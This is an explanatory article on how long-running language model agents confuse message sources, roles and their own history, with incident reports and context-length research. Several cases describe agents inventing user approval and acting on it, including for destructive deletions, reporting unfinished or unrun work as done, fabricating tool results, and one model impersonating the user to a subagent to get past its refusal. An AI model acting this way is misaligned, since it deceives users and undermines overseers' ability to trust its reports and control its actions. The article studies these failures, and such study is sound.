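# Role and Context Confusion in Long-Running Language Model Agents

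## What a long-running agent is and what it can be confused about

A language model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, requests an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and continues from there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some agents run for a few minutes while a person watches. Others run unsupervised for hours or weeks, and these sometimes abandon their task, mistake their own words for a user's, write to people who do not exist, or contradict what they wrote the day before. Role and context confusion is a collective name for such failures. They can happen because the model has only text to work from at each step.

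### The loop

The harness is the program around the model that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and keeps the record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a text called the prompt, which the server converts into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the server converts them back into text. That text is either a message to the user or a tool call, which asks the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness does what the model asked, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead, which returns control to the user. Bolin counts everything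 from the user's message to that final message as one turn, and a turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

A model's context is all the text it can read at a given step. The context window is the maximum length of that text in tokens, counting both the model's input and its new output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on, and gives its size as a million tokens for the company's current models.

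### Message roles and the chat template

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as one continuous stream of instructions, questions, retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning. To keep these apart, the application, not the model, gives each stretch of text a message role, a label for where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (text the model produced) and tool (the output of a program). Many models also write reasoning text before a reply or an action, and this text has its own label.

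The labels also determine how much weight the model should give a text. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages outrank developer messages, developer messages outrank user messages, and assistant and tool messages have no authority to give instructions. According to Ye and colleagues, a user label is meant to mark outside text that needs a response, an assistant or reasoning label marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue, and a tool label marks outside material that it should use but never obey. A model that mistakes the source of a text is therefore likely to respond to it incorrectly.

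An agent's assigned role is the job or character its operators give it, such as shopkeeper or seller, usually in a system or developer message near the start. This is different from a message role, and an agent can correctly track who is speaking but still stop following its assigned role.

The labels also don't always show who wrote a message. OpenAI defines "user" as including a catch-all for data that someone wants to show the model, so a person may not have typed a message with that label. For example, the Codex harness writes a user message to tell the model which folder it is working in, and another whenever the folder changes. Developers may also send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

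The model receives these labels as part of the text, not through a separate channel. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every model of this kind, whether or not it was trained for chat, continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template converts a list of labelled messages into one such sequence, using control tokens to mark where a message opens or closes. Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model. In one such pair, one model has markers around the user's messages only, while the other has a marker naming each speaker, and either would do drastically worse with the other's template. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises developers to register the markers as special tokens, which the software never splits.

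For most models, the chat template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. If a developer leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A chat-trained model can still write the user's half of a conversation, and the markers do much to prevent it from doing so.

### One exchange, seen twice

In Bolin's worked example, a programmer asks Codex for an architecture diagram in a file called README.md. After a while, the agent replies that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The programmer answers that this is not bad, but the bike shed is missing. The programmer sees three short messages from two speakers.

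The input the model receives when it must respond to the remark about the bike shed is much longer. It begins with a marker that opens a system message, followed by OpenAI's text, definitions of the available tools, and general instructions for the agent. A developer marker introduces a description of the folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. A user marker introduces standing instructions that the harness has gathered from several places, and a second introduces the harness's note on the current folder and command shell. The words the programmer typed about the diagram appear only after a third user marker. They are followed by the model's reasoning text (if the system has kept it), a tool call to print README.md, a tool marker, the contents of the file, and any further calls and results. An assistant marker precedes the sentence announcing the diagram, and a fourth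 user marker precedes the complaint about the bike shed. The input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's next message, after which the model writes.

All of this is one continuous sequence of tokens. In this conversation, four parts of the sequence have the user label, but the programmer typed only two of them.

### No memory except the text

Codex resends the whole history with every request, and the server doesn't rely on any stored conversation. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation for that part, which saves money but adds no information. In effect, the model rereads the entire history at every step. An agent "remembers" last Tuesday only through the text about it that is in its context now. If that text is missing or mislabeled, the model has no other record to check unless the harness supplies one.

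The text in an agent's context can change between turns, and reasoning is often removed first. By default, OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 have no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, while GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* reports that the template of Qwen 3, an open model, keeps only the reasoning that comes after the latest real user message. When earlier reasoning is removed, the agent still has a record of what it did but not of why it did it. This matters less in a long unattended job with no new user messages, because the whole chain of tool calls is one turn. It matters more if the harness wakes the agent every hour with a new message under the user label.

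When the context nears its limit, most harnesses compact it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines compaction as replacing older turns with a summary that the model writes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary is meant to preserve design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers warn that a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. Codex compacts automatically once the context passes a set length. The new context includes an encrypted item, so a person inspecting it cannot tell just by reading it what information the model still has.

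Agents can also keep external notes, which are files outside the context that they write and later read back. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, update and delete such files, which persist between sessions. A Claude agent that plays Pokémon kept tallies this way over thousands of game steps and used them to resume its training plans after its context was reset. Without notes or some other handover, each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before", in Anthropic's words as quoted by VentureBeat.

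None of this has to destroy the full history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the context from the session log, an append-only record of everything that happened. The log sits outside the model, and the agent can read parts of it. This separation is useful, but anyone investigating a failure may find that the log holds a complete and correct account of events the model could not see when it went wrong.

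### Four kinds of confusion

Imagine an agent that runs a small shop by email and answers to an owner. It could become confused in at least four ways.

| Failure | Definition | Example from the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the assigned role | The agent stops acting in the job it has and takes up another | It writes to its own supplier as a dissatisfied shopper and demands a refund |
| Source confusion | The agent treats text as if it came from someone other than its real author | It writes "yes, cut the prices" itself, then cuts them on the owner's supposed approval |
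| Audience confusion | The agent is wrong about who will read or receive what it writes | It emails instructions to a warehouse manager whom nobody ever hired |
| Losing or contradicting prior statements | The agent no longer uses, or denies, what it said or did earlier | It promises a customer delivery on Monday and on Tuesday denies having taken the order |

Ye and colleagues call the confusion in the second of these rows "role confusion." "Source confusion" is less ambiguous, because "role" can also mean the agent's job.

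These kinds of confusion overlap. An agent that mistakes its own sentence for the owner's will probably write back to thank the owner, and then it is wrong about its audience too. Audience confusion is unusual in that the context often doesn't contain the right answer. OpenAI acknowledges that, in applications built on its models, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that person sees. An agent that writes a progress report nobody will open may therefore have had no evidence to overlook, unlike one that misreads a clear label.

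Ordinary factual errors are different from these confusions. An agent that gives the wrong boiling point of ethanol is mistaken about the world, but it may still be right about its job, its correspondents and its record. OpenAI classifies a wrong medication dose as an execution error, in which the assistant understands the task but does it badly. The distinction is not always clear. If an agent says "I have sent the invoice" when no invoice went out, it makes a factual error, but the error is about its own history, so it belongs to the fourth kind of confusion.

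To deceive deliberately, an agent must write something that its own context or reasoning contradicts, and do so to achieve some end. A confused agent acts on its mistake even when there is nobody to mislead. Deception and confusion can be hard to distinguish from a transcript alone, and there may be cases in between. In the comments on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong post, one commenter worried that a model might come to invent a user's permission to skip a test, and so avoid any conflict between obeying and cheating.

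Attacks by outsiders are the third thing to set aside. Ye and colleagues define prompt injection as low-authority text taking on the authority of a higher message role, for instance when a web page hides a command made to look like the user's. An attacker writes that text to be misread, whereas the failures discussed here occur without anyone trying to cause them. The same weakness in the model could cause both, so experiments on attacks provide indirect evidence about unprompted confusion.

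### Why it matters that nobody is watching

Misattributing a message to a user is a small problem when the user is there to correct it. One user in the LessWrong discussion told Claude that they had not typed a message it had just acted on, and Claude dropped the matter. The user could correct it because they knew what they had typed, and that knowledge was not in the context. Agents left alone to monitor training runs, however, wrote themselves messages beginning with the word "Human" and changed their monitoring accordingly.

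Without a person present to correct it, the first mistake stays in the context, and the model reads it as part of the history at every later step. Further actions and messages build on it, so much of the recent text soon agrees with the error. Compaction can then produce a summary that includes the error but omits the evidence against it.

### The competing explanations

There are five explanations for these failures, and more than one may apply in a given case. The first is that the model uses the same information less well as the context grows, which is called long-context degradation or context rot. The second is that the model never reliably identifies who is speaking, because the labels are weak signals compared with the style and content of the text. The third is that the assigned role is a thin layer over a model that can play many characters, and the model shifts to another character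 under pressure or over time. The fourth is that the model uses its own earlier output, including errors, as a guide to what should come next. The fifth is that the fault lies outside the model, in a harness that drops, reorders or mislabels parts of the record. Psychologists have found similar failures in people, who also misjudge where a memory came from (a failure of source monitoring) and fill gaps with false accounts without knowing they are false (confabulation).

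## Recorded cases of agents confused about themselves and others

Most of the evidence for these failures comes from published accounts by people who were working with an agent when it went wrong. These accounts include details that benchmarks rarely record, such as what the agent wrote next and whether it backed down when somebody objected. But there are few of them, the writers chose incidents because they were strange, and hardly any accounts include the exact text in the model's context.

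### Claudius, the office shopkeeper

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the same job. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking Andon Labs staff to restock the fridge, and it kept external notes on matters such as its cash balance.

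Claudius held some false beliefs about its correspondents because the experiment's setup was misleading. Its email tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and some of the messages Claudius took for emails were really Slack messages.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius answered irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. During the exchange, which went on overnight, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. That is the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. From then on, Claudius wrote as though it were human.

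The next morning Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then describe an imaginary meeting with security, at which it was told that it had been modified to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this false explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

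Claudius's claims about Sarah and the security meeting are both false accounts of what it had done earlier. The claim about Sarah would also be a case of audience confusion if Claudius later wrote to her, but Anthropic doesn't report that it did. The blazer claim is harder to classify because Claudius lost only part of its assigned role. It was still acting as a shopkeeper when it offered to deliver the goods, but it had lost track of the fact that it was a program.

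The episode seems to have cost nobody any money, and the emails presumably never reached security, given the tool Claudius used to send them. Claudius also made up a Venmo account and for a time told customers to pay into it, which could have cost more.

Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It notes that Claudius had discovered some of the deceptions in the set-up, but does not claim that they were the cause. It also treats the case as an example of how unpredictable models are in long contexts. However, it does not say how much text Claudius was reading that afternoon, and it reports no attempt to rerun the same context to see whether Claudius would invent another person. The recovery is odd because a second invention ended the confusion, after the employees' corrections had produced only a burst of emails.

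According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs then moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions, and gave it a customer database, a web browser, reminders and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. They also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic describes no second episode of Claudius claiming to be human, but nobody can say which change, if any, prevented one, because the changes were made together and the episode might not have recurred anyway.

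Some odd behavior remained. Claudius now had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, and the two discussed business strategy in a shared Slack channel. Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been writing to each other all night and had moved from sales to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents said their session had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. This is a mild loss of the assigned role. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic notes, had many of the same blind spots, which may explain why neither steered the other back to sales. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the behavior.

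In another incident, staff were voting on a name for the manager agent. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. The proposed name then became "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the CEO. The project's overseers had to take back control. Because staff were trying to trick Claudius, this incident is closer to an attack than to the unprompted confusion of 31 March.

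### Coding agents that answered for the user

Sarah did not exist. In several reports from 2026, coding agents attributed invented messages to a real person, their own user.

Programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, reported two cases he had noticed since 27 January. He had been letting Claude deploy small websites with its permission checks switched off. In the first case, he asked it to run a local preview of an article and list the five worst typos. Claude found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and published again.

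In the second case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer. It said the results so far were enough, picked out a good fare to Johannesburg and promised to look up the remaining routes by hand.

Both cases are source confusion, but the first contains two events that may have different causes. Claude wrote a sentence as if it were the user and acted on it. Later, with the conversation in its context, it attributed the sentence to Dwyer. If the harness had stored the sentence under a user label in the meantime, Claude made this attribution by correctly reading an incorrect label.

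In April, Dwyer (2026) argued in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the harness was labeling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so sure of itself. He became less certain after some readers reported similar behavior in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. The problem also seemed to recur as conversations approached the limit of the context window. These are impressions without counts. Dwyer had seen the problem a few times in one day and then not for months, and he suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. He doesn't report how full the context was in his own cases, though proofreading one article probably didn't fill much of it.

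The only harm to Dwyer was a bad draft that stayed online until Claude replaced it. Other users had more at stake. In a Reddit post that Dwyer reproduces, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then claimed that the user had given the order. Dwyer doesn't say whether the machine was lost. Another user's Claude asked itself whether to commit its progress and took its own question as approval.

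Dwyer was there to notice the problem, but nobody was watching the agents that Edward James Young, co-founder of Geodesic Research, described in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Those agents were monitoring training runs in a loop and wrote themselves "Human:" messages. Young's two examples came from Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so a fault in a single model version can't explain both. He doesn't report how long the loops had been running or whether any training run was harmed. Still, a change to the monitoring is easy to miss, because the person relying on it has little reason to check.

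The user who corrected Claude in the comments on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* supplied an excerpt from late March that shows how the false message arose. Claude had asked whether to commit its work and update its instruction file. After a notice that a background agent had finished an experiment, a line appeared approving both requests and adding an unrequested decision about which adversary future experiments should use by default. In the excerpt, this line has the same bullet as Claude's other output, while the user's denial has a different one, so the screen showed the approval as Claude's own text. The model's input may have labeled it differently.

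This user flatly denied writing the line, while Dwyer only asked a question. A model that tends to agree with people might accept such a denial without checking, so Claude's quick agreement may not show better judgment than in Dwyer's case.

The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports a case with Opus 4.7 in a May 2026 version of Cursor. Blocks formatted as user input appeared in the conversation, containing messages the user had not sent, such as "I choose B" in Chinese. The same model failing in a similar way in two harnesses suggests that the model is the cause, though each harness could also have faults of its own. Claude Code did have a fault that spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes a bug, introduced on 26 March, that kept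 deleting older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

### Results and attacks that never happened

Other agents have invented the output of their tools, or events they claimed to have seen in it. The most detailed first-hand account is by the developer therealjhuber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*. He was building a hobby app, with Claude Code writing the changes and Codex reviewing them. He had used Claude Opus 4.7 for about ten days and had switched to Opus 4.8 that week. The session was very large and had been compacted repeatedly. Every turn also reloaded a long operating manual and a list of 127 tasks.

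At 02:32 on Saturday 30 May 2026, Claude acknowledged that it had merged a change that Codex had blocked. It had issued the merge command in the same batch as the command to read Codex's verdict, so the merge went through before the verdict was visible. The rest followed within half an hour:

- At 02:37 Claude wrote, in the description of a follow-up change, that a file it was reading had contained a prompt injection. The supposed attack tried to make it create an unrelated shortcut in git, the version-control program. Claude added that it had checked the real file and executed nothing.
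- At 02:39, before publishing this, it searched for such text, found none and withdrew the claim.
- At 02:51 it made the claim again. This time it placed the attack in one of Codex's audit files, and it asked the user how to proceed. He chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude replied that it had invented it.
- By 03:01 it had drafted a handover document for a fresh session, under explicit instructions not to hallucinate. The draft described a command that had printed a long run of integers. The command had really returned an empty list, and Claude caught the error on rereading.

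All of these are false accounts of the agent's own history, and the message at 02:51 also contradicts what Claude wrote twelve minutes earlier. No invented attack reached a public page. The harm was a premature merge that later needed a fix, and a decision the user made in good faith about an event that never happened.

Claude wrote the account's narrative of the night and extracted the quotations from its own transcript, which is an unusual weakness in the evidence. therealjhuber suggests that the manual's many warnings about prompt injection made an injection the most readily available explanation. He also points to the length of the session, saying that errors became more frequent as it grew, but he gives no counts. The recent change of model is another possible cause.

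Some invented results don't seem to require a long session. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others, whose results then come back empty or marked as canceled. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) describes two reports from Claude Code's public issue tracker of what Opus 4.8 sometimes did next. In issue 63538, it filled the gap with output that no tool had produced and an instruction that the user had never given. The invented instruction is the kind of source confusion Dwyer saw, but here the canceled calls appear to have triggered it. In issue 63884, the model began reporting results before the parallel tasks had finished.

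Some users reported that the trouble stopped when they went back to Opus 4.7. This summary comes from yurukusa, who has no connection with Anthropic but has an interest in the subject because they sell a handbook on such failures. The issues had 15 and 11 reactions in early June, which indicates how many readers cared but not how often the model failed. The proposed trigger is at least easy to test by cancelling half a batch of calls and checking what the model reports.

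Wu Long's *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code* describes another case, in which a user asked the agent OpenClaw for a script to read a data file and print basic statistics. The tool returned a clear error message that the python command could not be found, but the agent reported column names and row counts. It also said that the script was saved in the user's workspace, where there was no such file. The user had made one simple request, so a long history is an unlikely cause. Wu Long calls the agent's report a lie. Lying explains the exchange about as well as confusion does, because the agent had the error message in its context and reported success anyway.

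Models can also wrongly say that they made up real results. *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a model that looked up football results with a sports tool and a web search, then answered from them. A few turns later, or when the user asked whether this was a simulation, the model said it had made up the answer, denied having run the searches and gave several incompatible explanations. So when a model says it invented something, that may be false. In therealjhuber's case, the better evidence is the search that found no trace of the attack, provided it ran as Claude reported.

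### What Anthropic has counted

User reports can't show how often this confusion happens, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without it. System cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, come closest to giving the total number of sessions.

For the card on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) sampled 886 transcripts of everyday work with an almost finished version of the model, and had Claude search them for clear mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 (1.8%) it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In 3 (0.3%), it invented key details. In one of these, the model opened a session to test a possible security flaw, did nothing in it, and then wrote in its test report that the flaw was there. Three cases are too few for a stable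 estimate, and the counts omit any mistakes that Claude missed.

Anthropic also scores models on "input hallucination" in simulated scenarios, but the score combines misrepresentations of files, tool outputs and earlier user messages. A bad score could therefore come from misquoting a spreadsheet or from inventing the user's consent.

Two examples in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, are closer to what Dwyer and Young saw. In one, the model needed the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and it supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please". The user had sent some form of approval after the model mentioned deleting a job to free computing power, but had not written those words. In the other, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up,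 had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. As in Young's loops, an agent that was monitoring something invented a message that changed the monitoring.

The model may have invented the approval deliberately rather than out of confusion. Anthropic lists the incident among cases of the model working around restrictions, and another case on that list looks deliberate. A subagent (a second copy of the model, given part of the job) had refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that a new subagent might mistake its opening prompt for the user's instruction, so it started one with a message that claimed to be from the user by name. Claude Code's automatic permission check blocked the command. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's reasoning for the invented quotation, so a reader can't tell whether the model falsely remembered the approval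 or knowingly made it up.

Anthropic publishes no separate rate for invented or misattributed approval. It gives a rate of under 0.01% of monitored completions for the workarounds and under 0.001% for a group of erratic behaviors that includes the invented praise, but both groups also contain unrelated faults, such as slightly wrong web addresses. Per-completion rates also understate the risk to a long-running agent. If each completion independently had a 0.01% chance of a given fault, about one in twenty sessions of 500 completions would contain it.

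## The view that long contexts weaken the model's use of what it was told

The accounts of Dwyer and therealjhuber both suggest that agents fail more often late in long sessions. One explanation is that what the agent was told is still in its context but affects the model's output less and less as other text is added.

This view has a lot in its favor, since it doesn't require a fault in the harness or a second character inside the model. An agent that reads on Monday that it is a program running a shop still has that sentence in its context on Friday, among perhaps a hundred thousand tokens of emails, stock lists and notes. Nothing has contradicted the sentence, but it is now a smaller part of what the model reads. The view also explains why some agents behave well only at first, and why some instructions work again once somebody repeats them.

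Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025). One author recalls that the study began when she or a colleague was reading the records of a coding agent and saw that it repeated the same mistakes and lost critical information as it went on.

### How attention dilutes

Before a language model produces a token, it scores every earlier token in the context by comparing it with the current position. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model mixes information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. This operation is called attention, and the model repeats it in many parallel units, called heads, and successive layers.

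Because the weights must add up to 1, each new token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose that one token matters, such as the word "never" in an instruction, and that its score is higher by s than the scores of n other tokens, which all score the same. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, so the relevant token counts for e^s and each of the others for 1. The weight of the relevant token is then

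w = e^s / (e^s + n)

If the relevant token's score advantage s is 8, e^s is about 2,981. The token then has an attention weight of about 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 0.03 among 100,000, although the instruction has not changed. To bring the weight back to 0.75, the score advantage would have to rise from 8 to about 12.6. Keeping the weight constant requires the advantage to grow with the logarithm of the number of other tokens.

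These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any model. In a real model, the other tokens do not all score the same, different attention heads respond to different features, and a small weight in one layer may be enough if later layers build on it. Real models waste attention even in short contexts. Many put much of their weight on the first few tokens, known as attention sinks, when nothing else is clearly relevant. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that on one 4,096-token sample of agent work, a model with ordinary fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context. A training method designed to counter dilution raised this to 41.4%, so the problem is partly due to training.

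Developers can counter dilution in several ways. The most direct is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context's length, a correction that follows from the formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes this method and two others. One adds a constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no relevant matches contributes almost nothing. The other selects a shortlist of documents first and ignores the rest, which keeps n small.

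Researchers still disagree on how strongly to scale the attention scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, found proposals ranging from the square root of log n to the square of log n, where n is the number of tokens in the context. They prove that the right rate depends on how many competing tokens score close to the best one. If the scaling is too weak, attention does not separate the top candidates, and if it is too strong, attention collapses onto very few tokens. According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), a single factor for the whole model cannot be enough because different attention heads need different scaling.

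### What longer inputs do to accuracy

The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which placed the document that answered a question at different positions among other documents. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarizes the result: models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle.

Later tests have not consistently found that models use the start and end of a long input better than the middle. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favored the most recent text and often did better with the middle than with the start. In 2025, Chroma placed the relevant information at 11 positions and found no notable difference on its task. The *HELMET* pattern would be the most worrying for agents, because their assigned role usually appears near the start.

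In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to always reply in French and the other to always reply with joy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and ran a short program, such as a language detector, to check whether the reply still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, although it had seen only the messages written under that prompt and not the prompt itself.

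Li and colleagues tracked how much attention one head paid to the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If new tokens were only diluting attention, the share would decline smoothly no matter who wrote them, so the other speaker's text seems to have had an effect beyond its length. Boosting attention to the system prompt also kept the chatbot closer to its instructions, and harmed its other abilities less than two rival remedies did. This suggests that lost attention was part of the reason the chatbot drifted from its instructions, at least in these models, which are now old and, in LLaMA2-7B's case, could read only 4,096 tokens.

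Chroma's tests kept the difficulty of each task fixed and varied the amount of text. In one test, models answered questions about a user's chat history, given either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both. In another test, Chroma added sentences that nearly answered the question. Even one such sentence lowered accuracy, and the drop grew as the text got longer. GPT models often gave confident wrong answers.

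Chroma offers no mechanism for its results, and dilution doesn't easily explain one of them. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, even though shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens the model's attention is spread over.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) report a more serious difficulty in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between, and tested separately whether a model could recite the facts and whether it could solve the problem. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space.

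Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler in two open models so the models could not attend to it. In the formula, this returns n to its short-context value. Performance still dropped. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. Dilution therefore can't be the whole cause. Masking removes the competing words but keeps the distance between the facts and the question, and Du and colleagues suspect that training gives models a positional bias.

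The commercial models' scores in the study mostly fell less. With blank filler, GPT-4o dropped by at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, although a Claude model dropped by 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. A simple remedy was to have the model first write out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from those alone. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's score on math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

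### Old facts that compete with new ones

A working agent's context also fills with outdated information. If a price changes, the old price stays in the context beside the new one. When earlier information disrupts the recall of later information, psychologists call this proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard psychological test of interference for language models. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 categories, in which "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, and must give the last value of each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the total length constant. Models with more parameters resisted interference significantly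 better, but models with larger context windows did not. Telling a model to ignore the earlier updates helped very little.

The attention formula also shows why an outdated value does more damage than unrelated text. If ten old prices that score 7 are added to the case with 1,000 other tokens, where the current price scores 8, the weight on the current price falls from 0.75 to about 0.20. It would take almost 11,000 more unrelated tokens to cause the same drop.

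Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, studied a failure that this weakening might cause in agents. In state drift, as they call it, the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. In one test, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash conversation histories that were certain to contain every fact it needed. It got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judge models from two families agreed that 16 of those errors were state drift, more than any other kind. The true number is probably lower, since human annotators attributed errors to drift less often than the judges did.

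They also built a benchmark of 234 invented histories with deliberate traps. In one type of trap, somebody works out a figure from a number that later changes, and the agent has to redo the calculation instead of quoting the old result. With the full history in context, GPT-5.4-Nano gave the right answer 27.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 14.9%. DeepSeek fell for the trap in 64% of cases.

These histories are only about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long, a tiny part of a modern context window, so an agent can act on a stale fact long before its context is full. Long jobs may still make this more common, because facts have more time to change.

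### Agents that fill their own context

In most of these tests, the model receives a finished text. An agent instead decides what to read, and everything it reads or writes makes its context longer. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured the effect with 15 realistic office tasks. In one, the agent has to collect exam dates from a course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the environment grows, in this case with more courses and emails, until reading all of it would take 256,000 tokens. Each score in the table is the percentage of 75 runs in which the agent completed the task correctly.

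| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Some of this decline has little to do with attention. A larger environment has more records, so the agent has more chances to miss one. The harness also cut off the oldest text when a context exceeded the model's limit, which was 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. But Zeng and colleagues also saw mistakes that were rare in short contexts. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a store that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Better management of the context helped. When GPT-5.2 could write code that called the tools and returned only the final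 result, its score at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested somewhat newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Neither benchmark's published results cover the models released in the second half of 2026, which may do much better.

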